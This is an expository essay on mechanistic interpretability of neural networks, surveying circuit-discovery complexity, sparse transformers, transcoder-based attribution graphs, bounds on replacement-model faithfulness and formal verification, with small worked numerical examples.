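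Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to stop experts from explaining why a model produces its outputs. He suggests, but does not prove, that no small model is opaque in this way. He treats how training produced the weights as a separate question. Even a network with two parameters can be opaque in that respect, because their values may depend on the order of thousands of training examples.

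The hypothesis is plausible if explaining a model means tracing its calculations, but less convincing if it means agreeing on what they are for. Even Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR network had thousands of consistent interpretations. Shrinking a network makes it possible to trace its calculations, but two people who do so may still describe them differently.

If size is the problem, the obvious remedy is a summary. Søgaard describes the task as minimising

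discrepancy between summary and network + λ · size of summary,

where λ sets how heavily length counts against a summary. He compares this with summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page, which means leaving out more. This is Rudin's complaint about post-hoc explanations again. Removing parameters does not solve the problem either. Some methods can discard 19 out of every 20 with little loss of performance, but a network of a million parameters would still have 50,000.

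### A program without its source code

In an online debate about whether neural networks should be called white boxes, one side argued that they should, because researchers can read and change everything inside them with essentially no effort. A critic replied by imagining a terabyte-sized program compiled into machine instructions. A software engineer could look at every bit of it, run it one step at a time and use tools that partly reconstruct the original code. The critic predicted that most engineers would still say it was closer to a black box.

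The other side answered that networks are easier to change than programs. The gradient shows how to adjust each weight to get more of some desired behaviour, so anyone can retrain a network without understanding it. The critic accepted this but said that being able to adjust something is different from understanding it. Anyone can understand a simple thermostat after half a minute's explanation, even if its dial is broken and it cannot be adjusted, while a sealed box covered in knobs may be easy to adjust even if nobody knows how it works.

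An auditor needs to understand a model more than to adjust it, because retraining a model until it behaves well does not establish why it behaved badly or whether the cause is gone. A trained network is in one respect harder to understand than a compiled program, because it never had human-readable source code that an auditor could try to reconstruct.

### Which questions about circuits are hard to answer?

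Software can search for a circuit, so nobody has to read all the weights to find one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation the search requires. It covers multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form the MLP blocks of a transformer, and treats each neuron as a separate part.

Their results use a standard classification of problems. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but a method that quickly found answers in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted such methods for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For behaviour on given inputs, Adolfi and colleagues found the following:

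| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output by itself? | NP-complete |
| Are there at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete |
| Are there at most k neurons whose activations on one input give that input's output when copied into runs on others? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | Hard in general, manageable if the set is small |
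| Which neurons respond strongly to every example in one group and to none in another? | Quick |
| What is one circuit that gives the output, and one neuron it can't do without? | Quick |

Yavuz could answer a question like the fourth for 12 neurons by trying every subset, but doing the same for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ tests.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, given standard assumptions, most of the hard questions about circuits stay hard even when quantities like the network's depth and the circuit's size are small. Some other hard problems become manageable in such cases, depending on how the work grows. If it grows as 2ᵏ · n, then a network with n = 1,000,000 neurons and a circuit with k = 10 requires about a billion steps, which a computer can manage. If it grows as nᵏ, the same case requires 10⁶⁰ steps, far too many to run. Adolfi and colleagues also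 proved that no quick method can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Software can answer the quick question about a circuit and one indispensable neuron by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. At the input (1, 0), the three-neuron network outputs 1, and h₂ is inactive. If the software removes h₂ first, the output stays at 1, and removing h₁ then changes it to 0. The software reports the circuit containing only h₁. If it removes h₁ first, the output changes immediately, so it reports a circuit containing both neurons, although h₂ contributes nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods work like this, which would explain why these methods often leave unnecessary parts in a circuit and why small changes in their settings can produce different circuits.

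### Finding an answer and checking one

These results limit our ability to find explanations more than our ability to check them. If a company gives an auditor a circuit and says that it reproduces the model's output on a particular input, the auditor can check the claim by running the circuit once on that input, even if the company spent months finding the circuit.

Other claims about the same circuit are harder to check. To confirm that it is the smallest, an auditor may have to rule out an enormous number of smaller ones. It is also hard to confirm that the output stays the same after any k removals, though one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Claims about all possible inputs are harder still. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit of limited size that matches the network on every input belongs to a class believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems. The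 extra difficulty comes from having to cover every input, since nobody can run them all. This is part of their explanation for why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

Smaller and more readable models don't avoid the problem entirely. Adolfi and colleagues proved that even with one hidden layer, it is hard to find the smallest set of input features whose values fix the output. This strengthened results from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) and similar work. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proved that some simple questions are intractable even for decision trees, including one about cases whose classification would survive a change to any single feature. A person can follow how a readable model classifies one case and still be unable to answer a general question about the model.

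These worst-case results mean that no quick method works on every network, but the networks on which a method fails may be artificial ones that training would never produce. Software for NP-complete problems often handles practical cases well, and Adolfi and colleagues note that some circuit questions could be translated into a form such software accepts. They also say that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far is against this because current search methods give inconsistent results. That evidence is indirect, since a poor search method could also give inconsistent results on an easy problem.

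### Do complex systems have short explanations?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the difficulty is more basic than a shortage of computing power. They compare AI models to weather systems, living organisms and minds, in which many parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules. Drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it, because many small influences shaped the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reasons by steps a person could grasp.

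They also argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model could probably have been far smaller to begin with. A paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of a terabyte. An explanation that keeps only the main patterns will lose the unusual cases, where they expect many of the dangers to be. As evidence that the work of explaining models doesn't scale, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of effort, researchers identified components involved in one task, but those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

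The compression argument works against a complete explanation in a paragraph, which few researchers promise. It is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. The account of how GPT-2 small picks out "Mary" fits in a paragraph and can leave out everything else the model has learned. But partial explanations can also miss unusual cases, since a circuit that accounts for ordinary sentences may not operate on the one prompt that makes a model do something dangerous.

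In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball accepts that people can measure everything inside a network exactly but doubts that they will ever fully understand one. He draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to carry out every step. He also quotes Olah, whose earlier essay praised the advantages of access, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" because its features hardly ever appear.

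Irreducibility would rule out a shortcut for computing every output, but not true general statements about the network. For example, the bound on the three-neuron network's output holds for infinitely many inputs. It is not known whether large networks allow many useful statements like this, and neither Ball nor Wolfram has proved that they do not.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, does not name Hendrycks and Hiscott but answers the general position that explanations must grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He grants that current methods may not be good enough and treats this as a reason to look for better ones.

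This is a good argument for continuing the research, but it does not show that short, faithful explanations exist. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but they did not choose the weights. Potts acknowledges that he still has no success story in AI safety to point to, and writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks today, he would rely mainly on testing its behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the hypothesis that networks contain explanations people can extract, but Hendrycks and Hiscott call this an assumption.

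### Building up understanding in layers

Programmers understand a program through its functions rather than by reading its machine instructions. Each function has a job that its name describes, so they can use one that sorts a list without remembering how it sorts. Someone could hope to understand a network in the same way, with features made from neurons, circuits made from features, and general strategies made from circuits. The three-step account of the indirect-object task already works like this, since it ignores the roughly 200,000 weights inside each attention head. Adolfi and colleagues also recommend framing questions in terms of such intermediate units to avoid the hard searches.

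The comparison with software is weakened by a difference in how the two are made. Programmers give functions clear boundaries and would treat hidden interference between them as a bug, whereas training does not impose such boundaries. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when name mover heads are missing. A well-organised program would have this kind of backup only if somebody had written it.

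Each higher level therefore needs its own tests, and errors can build up. If four levels of description each preserved 90% of the behaviour of the level below, and the losses compounded, the top level would preserve about 66%. Interchange interventions can measure the loss at each level, provided someone has specified that level's description exactly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Their weather comparison suggests that they accept higher-level explanations and object mainly to assembling them from small parts. But high-level patterns can also mislead, as the direction that supposedly tracked an expert's choice did in Eftekharizadeh's experiment.

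### Letting machines do the reading

A computer reading a million parameters a second could read a trillion in under 12 days. AI systems could also propose what the parts do, test the proposals and write up the results. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, expect that researchers may need such automation to make sense of large circuits. They suspect that the lack of simple units for describing a network's computations limits this automation.

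Having a machine read the description would remove the limit on reading speed, but someone would still have to check the machine's report. A report as detailed as the network would be too long for anyone to read, while a shorter one would leave things out, and its readers would not know what was missing.

Sampling helps with part of the audit. Suppose a machine wrote a report with a million claims about a network's parts, and an auditor tested 300 of them, chosen at random, and found no errors. The auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims were false. But nearly 10,000 claims could still be false, possibly including the few that matter most. The auditor could focus on claims about dangerous behaviour, but testing the report's claims can't reveal a mechanism that is missing from the report.

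Using a machine to read the network is therefore most useful when each claim it produces is specific enough to fail a test, because the auditor can then check the claim however the machine reached it. A machine-written proof would be better still, since a small program can verify it and the auditor doesn't have to trust the machine that wrote it. Short labels for what a neuron responds to are harder to check because they are more open to interpretation.

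### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can try to train a network that has less to explain, instead of explaining an ordinary one. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. In a paper published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

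The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

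The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similarly small parts, and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals, one for the presence of an opening quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. The parts in this account are smaller and more precisely described than "an attention head that moves names".

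Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes a plain list or a list nested inside another. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for plain ones. In a simplified example, a plain list has one opening bracket and a nested list has two. If each text has 10 words and symbols, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 words and symbols, its average drops to 0.1, which is below the threshold.

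The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake on long lists. Gao and colleagues also made it fail by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Both failures followed from the circuit and were not obvious from the task, which makes them better evidence than a high faithfulness score alone. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests they may do something similar but doesn't establish that they use the same circuit.

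Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger sparse models offered a better balance, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models.

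Human effort is another limit. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. At nine connections a day, interpreting a model with 10 million connections would take more than 4,000 working years. The work might go faster as researchers learned to recognise recurring patterns, or slower on harder tasks. Although the bracket circuit is small, six of its channels have 283 connections to other parts of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

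Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, because activations that an explanation treated as equivalent were interchangeable on only some tasks. They tested circuits by fixing the supposedly irrelevant parts of the model at their average values. Giving those parts random values from normal use is a stricter test, and early experiments suggested that it was much harder to pass. Gao and colleagues argue that averaging is unlikely to make a circuit look much better than it is, and they confirmed that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages the model's performance on the task. But a circuit that passes the averaging test may still depend on a constant signal from neurons that the explanation leaves out.

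The approach has much in common with Rudin's recommendation. It also applies the constraint throughout the network, which answers part of Madsen and colleagues' objection to networks that are only partly readable. But Gao and colleagues report a clear loss of capability on code, whereas Rudin claimed no loss of accuracy on tabular data. Gao and colleagues' explanations are also still post-hoc, because sparse training makes the circuits smaller and easier to test but does not supply the explanation.

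To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one and added components that translate activations between them. In two early experiments, they changed a readable signal in a sparse model, translated the change, and moved the ordinary model's answer in the expected direction. An auditor who used a sparse model this way would be studying one network to learn about another, so they would need to know how closely the two matched.

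## What is checked when a readable substitute stands in for the network?

Gao and colleagues' sparse models, trained alongside an ordinary one, are a variant of a widely used approach. Researchers leave the original network unchanged, train a second, more readable network to imitate part of it, and take their explanation from the second one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that many published claims about what happens inside a language model are actually about such a replacement network. Checking one of these claims requires finding out whether it is true of the replacement and whether the replacement works like the original.

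### Why single neurons are poor units

Researchers build replacements because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that attention heads and neurons in animal brains do too. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

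Two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. Suppose text about cats sets their activations to (1, 0), text about taxes sets them to (−0.5, 0.87), and text about Norway sets them to (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is at −0.5 for both taxes and Norway, so neither label alone describes it. But the three pairs of activations point in different directions, 120 degrees apart, and each direction corresponds to one concept.

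### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It takes the activations h at one point in the network, turns them into a longer list of features a, and then tries to rebuild h from the features:

a = φ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

SAE(h) = W_dec · a + b_dec ≈ h

The matrices W and the constants b are the autoencoder's weights, which researchers train separately from the network's. The function φ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Training penalises error in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once, so only a few features are active on any word. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for 768 activations.

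In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could have one feature for each of the three directions. For a text about cats, the features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before φ and 1, 0 and 0 after it, so the rebuilt activations are exactly right. For a text about both cats and taxes, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The features for the right two concepts are active, but at 0.5 each instead of 1, so the rebuilt activations are (0.25, 0.43), half the size they should be.

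A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It receives the input h of an MLP block and has to reproduce the block's output:

TC(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h)

An autoencoder therefore describes what the activations contain, while a transcoder stands in for a computation. It can do so accurately on its training examples and still work differently from the original. Here is a readable substitute for the three-neuron network:

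a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

ŷ = a₁ + a₂

The substitute gives the correct output for all four combinations of 0 and 1, and it is easier to read than the original network. The feature a₁ means "only the first input is on", a₂ means "only the second is on", and they are never active together. But no neuron in the original compares the two inputs. At (½, ½), the original gives 1 and the substitute gives 0.

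In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that, for language models, even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the one it replaces.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used transcoders to trace how a language model arrives at a particular answer. They studied a small research model with 18 layers and a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

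a(ℓ) = φ(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation of the MLP output y(ℓ). Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y over all layers, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

They then replaced every MLP block in the research model with the transcoder's imitation. The resulting model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out words that the original predicted wrongly and words it predicted with 80% confidence or more, so the figure does not describe ordinary text, where many words are easy to predict.

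A model that agrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer. To explain one prompt, the researchers therefore record what the transcoder gets wrong on it and add the difference back:

y(ℓ) = ŷ(ℓ) + e(ℓ)

They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values on that prompt. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original's outputs. This is not evidence that its features are right, because e is defined as whatever the transcoder missed, so a transcoder with random weights would also match exactly once corrected.

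An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected replacement on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next words. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

the activation of s multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

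For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku shows several parallel paths. One leads from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to features for a sum that ends in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and all the paths together give 95.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said the examples they published were the successes.

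### What the error terms leave unexplained

An error term appears in the graph as a node with arrows leading out but none leading in. It affects the answer, but nobody can trace where it came from or say what it means. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled letters and capitals, for a program that searches files for passwords. Ameisen and colleagues found features related to refusal, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had set off the refusal. The transcoder's training data included little text like this, so its poor imitation of the network is unsurprising, but unusual prompts are often the ones an auditor most wants explained.

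The researchers use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from non-error sources. For a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence started from error terms, and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37 and the completeness score was 0.78.

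Some omissions do not show up as errors. Because attention is held fixed, the graph records which words the model took information from but not why it attended to them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the induction step, the search for what followed "Aunt" before. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), later work by the same group, adds an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

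A cross-layer transcoder can also reproduce the activations in fewer steps than the original model uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into features in the first layer and no longer shows the reinforcement. If the original model does work by such reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but shows the wrong mechanism.

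### Testing a graph on the original model

Because the graph describes a substitute, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them on the original network. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" feature in the sum 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. These results support the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the size of the sum, but not a simple account of what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is missing.

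Some of these tests were almost certain to succeed. To calculate a direct arrow from one feature to another, the researchers combine the transcoder weights that write the first feature's output with those that read the second feature's input. The experiment then changes the first feature and measures the second through the same weights. Attention is held fixed in both steps. If the graph shows that A directly excites B, suppressing A will almost inevitably weaken B. Researchers learn more by checking whether the features after B also respond as predicted. They also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation.

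A broader check gave moderately good results. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement and the original network. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (the maximum is 1), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. These results therefore support the graphs' account of neighbouring steps better than their account of a whole path from prompt to answer.

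Other people can repeat part of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Anthropic has not published Haiku's weights, so outsiders cannot re-run the sum or the password example on the original model.

### Labels written by machines

Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so software collects passages on which a feature is active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model usually scores the description as well. In one common method, it uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the score measures how well its predictions match the real activations.

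A good score means that the label predicts the feature's activity on the sampled passages, but another label might predict it equally well. From examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues took one of Haiku's features to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, so both labels would get a perfect score on a sample whose only sums ending in 5 were of this kind. A sample that included 7 + 8 would distinguish the labels, because that sum ends in 5 but the feature wouldn't respond to it.

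The researchers found the mistake because they could record the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no complete list of inputs on which to check a label like "harmful request". Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A real "say 'during'" feature would be active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew.

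A score of this kind also compares the label with a feature of the replacement, so it doesn't test whether the original network uses anything similar. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got label scores similar to those for trained models. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with some saliency maps. A random network still responds more strongly to some texts than others, and a language model can often describe what those texts share.

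Two analysts may start from different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose report that autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data learn different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists this instability among the failures of sparse autoencoders.

### Do the strongest features survive a paraphrase?

Ladner and Althoff tested whether a replacement shows the same features when the wording changes slightly. They used published autoencoders and transcoders for models from five families, and 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence they picked a word with many dictionary meanings and changed the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rewrite the text.

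They did not simply compare the features on the original sentence with those on each paraphrase. They recorded the network's activations at the chosen word for all the paraphrases and drew the smallest box that contained them, meaning a range for each activation. Software then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those on the original sentence. The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index:

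J = number of features on both lists / number of features on either list

Two identical lists score 1. Two lists of 20 with 10 features in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average score over all layers, and its last column gives the score for the worst layer.

| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All synonyms | Rewritten | Rewritten, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
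| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

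An overlap of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.05 means that about 2 do. Neither type of replacement is consistently more stable. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its autoencoder, while for Gemma 2 the order was reversed.

These figures are lower than a comparison of actual sentences would give, because the search looked for the worst point in the box. The box contains many combinations of activations that none of the paraphrases produced and perhaps no text could. The true minimum may be lower still, because the search can miss the worst point.

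Overlap may also be low because the network reacts differently to the new wording, in which case a good replacement should identify different features. A poor replacement can still have high overlap. Ladner and Althoff imagine one that always identifies the same features whatever the input, which would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing. They therefore measure separately how far the replacement departs from the network.

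### Putting a bound on the gap

Ladner and Althoff call a replacement δ-equivalent to the network at some layer if, for every point h in the box,

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder.

The bars with the ∞ sign mean the largest difference in any single number. If δ is 0.5, for example, no number in the imitation is off by more than 0.5 anywhere in the box. The paper calls a replacement faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", without specifying how small.

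The box contains infinitely many points, so nobody can test them all. A program called a verifier instead calculates a range that must contain every possible difference. For example, suppose each input to the three-neuron network and its readable substitute can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1.

1. Find the range of what enters each neuron. For a₁ this is x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. Replace each bend with a straight line and an allowance for error. When z is between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 0.1.
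3. Add up the results. In a₁ + a₂ the two straight lines cancel, which leaves a value between 0 and 0.2.
4. Subtract this from the original. In this region the original is exactly 2 − x₁ − x₂, between −0.2 and 0.2, so the difference lies between −0.4 and 0.2.

The substitute is therefore guaranteed to be within 0.4 of the original everywhere in the box. A search for points where the two differ finds a gap of 0.2, for example at (0.9, 0.9), where the original gives 0.2 and the substitute gives 0. The smallest valid δ is thus between 0.2 and 0.4. It is actually 0.2, and the verifier's bound of 0.4 is higher because its straight lines include some combinations that cannot occur.

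Ladner and Althoff applied the same two-sided method to language models, using a search to find the lower figure and a verifier to prove the upper one. They checked one layer at a time because a verifier's allowances for error build up over many layers. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. They also used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to confirm the steps they had added to the standard method.

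In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the gap for the median sentence was between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced with a synonym, and between 0.187 and 1.935 when the sentence was rewritten. In all the models, the gap widened in later layers. The search also found larger gaps there, so the widening was not only due to the verifier becoming less precise. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacements for later layers are arguably too inaccurate to interpret.

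They then retrained OpenAI's autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to reduce the whole range of possible errors in the box, as well as the error on the original sentence. This lowered the proven bound by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which makes the result easier to read. But the bound was very loose to begin with. In one set of runs with the default settings, the median bound after retraining was still 50.5, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 872.

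Retraining did not help for every box size. When Ladner and Althoff used boxes that extended 0.01 in each direction, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. With boxes ten times as wide, it lowered the bound from 320 to 95. Retraining seems to have made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate close to the original activations but reduced its errors further away.

A similar calculation can prove that some features will stay among the strongest 20. The verifier works out the lowest and highest values that each feature can take in the box. A feature is certain to keep its place if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. For the retrained autoencoder, only 2 or 3 of the original 20 features passed. The other 17 or 18 might also stay, but the verifier could not prove that they would.

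Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to the language model. They found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time, so its internal features probably change too. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since the prediction stayed the same in the other 79%. Comparing how stable the features are in these two groups of sentences would help show how much of the problem comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder.

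### Rudin's objection to a second model

Rudin objects that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. This objection also applies to replacement networks, because the analyst is again explaining the model by interpreting a second one that only approximates it. Adding error terms moves the disagreement between the two into nodes that nobody can interpret.

People with the weights can measure how much the substitute disagrees with the network at each layer, on any input they choose, and can sometimes prove a limit on the disagreement for a whole region of activations. This advantage comes from the access rather than the type of explanation, since the weights could in principle also let someone bound how far LIME's formula departs from a network near one input.

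Even when the error bound δ is small, the replacement's labels may be wrong, and two replacements with equally small errors can divide the same activations into different features. Separate bounds for each layer also do not add up to a bound for the whole model, which matters because an attribution graph may depend on features from every layer. To join the bounds, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every possible output of one layer falls inside the box assumed for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes were about five times too small for this.

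## What can be proved from the weights?

With the weights, one can sometimes prove a claim for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tried. The claim may be about behaviour, such as that the three-neuron network's output never exceeds 1, or about an explanation, such as that the neuron h₁ alone accounts for the output whenever the two inputs add up to 1 or less. Both of these claims can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The second holds because h₂ is zero when the sum is at most 1, so the output y equals h₁ and a circuit containing only h₁ reproduces it exactly.

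Proving a limit on a network's output is separate from explaining what its neurons do. Someone could prove that y never exceeds 1 without considering what either middle neuron is for. Even if they then described both neurons correctly, that description might not be enough to work out how high y can go.

### Verification without understanding

Neural network verifiers, like the one Ladner and Althoff used on replacement networks, can also prove claims about behaviour. The user specifies a region of inputs and an outcome that should never occur there. For example, the region might be every image that differs only slightly from a photograph of a stop sign, and the outcome might be any answer other than "stop". The verifier then uses the weights, without any explanation of what they are for, to prove that no input in the region leads to that outcome or to find one that does, unless it runs out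 of time first.

If a verifier's straight-line approximations give too wide a range, the verifier can split the problem into cases. This works because a neuron that sets negative totals to zero is either on or off, and it responds in a straight line in each state. Suppose both inputs to the three-neuron network lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Where their sum is at most 1, h₂ is off and y equals the sum, so y lies between 0.8 and 1. Where the sum is greater than 1, h₂ is on and y equals 2 minus the sum, so y lies between 0.6 and 1. Together the two cases prove that y stays between 0.6 and 1.

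Each neuron whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 24 such neurons can produce up to 16.8 million. The general problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that arise in circuit discovery. Whether a verifier can handle a network therefore depends on the size of the region as well as the number of parameters.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used α,β-CROWN, which they call the leading verifier, on four small image networks. One classifies handwritten digits and has 10,479 parameters. Another classifies traffic signs and, judging by its layer sizes, has about 270,000. GPT-2 small has more than 400 times as many parameters as the traffic-sign network. Hadad and colleagues say verification is still limited for the most advanced models but is improving quickly.

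Verifiers mostly prove claims about how a network behaves on inputs close to particular ones. They do not usually prove how often it is right across all its inputs, but an explanation of the network may help to prove this.

### A network that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on a very small transformer that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP block and, judging by the sizes of its matrices, 8,320 parameters. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. On average, the copies gave the right answer for 99.92% of all inputs.

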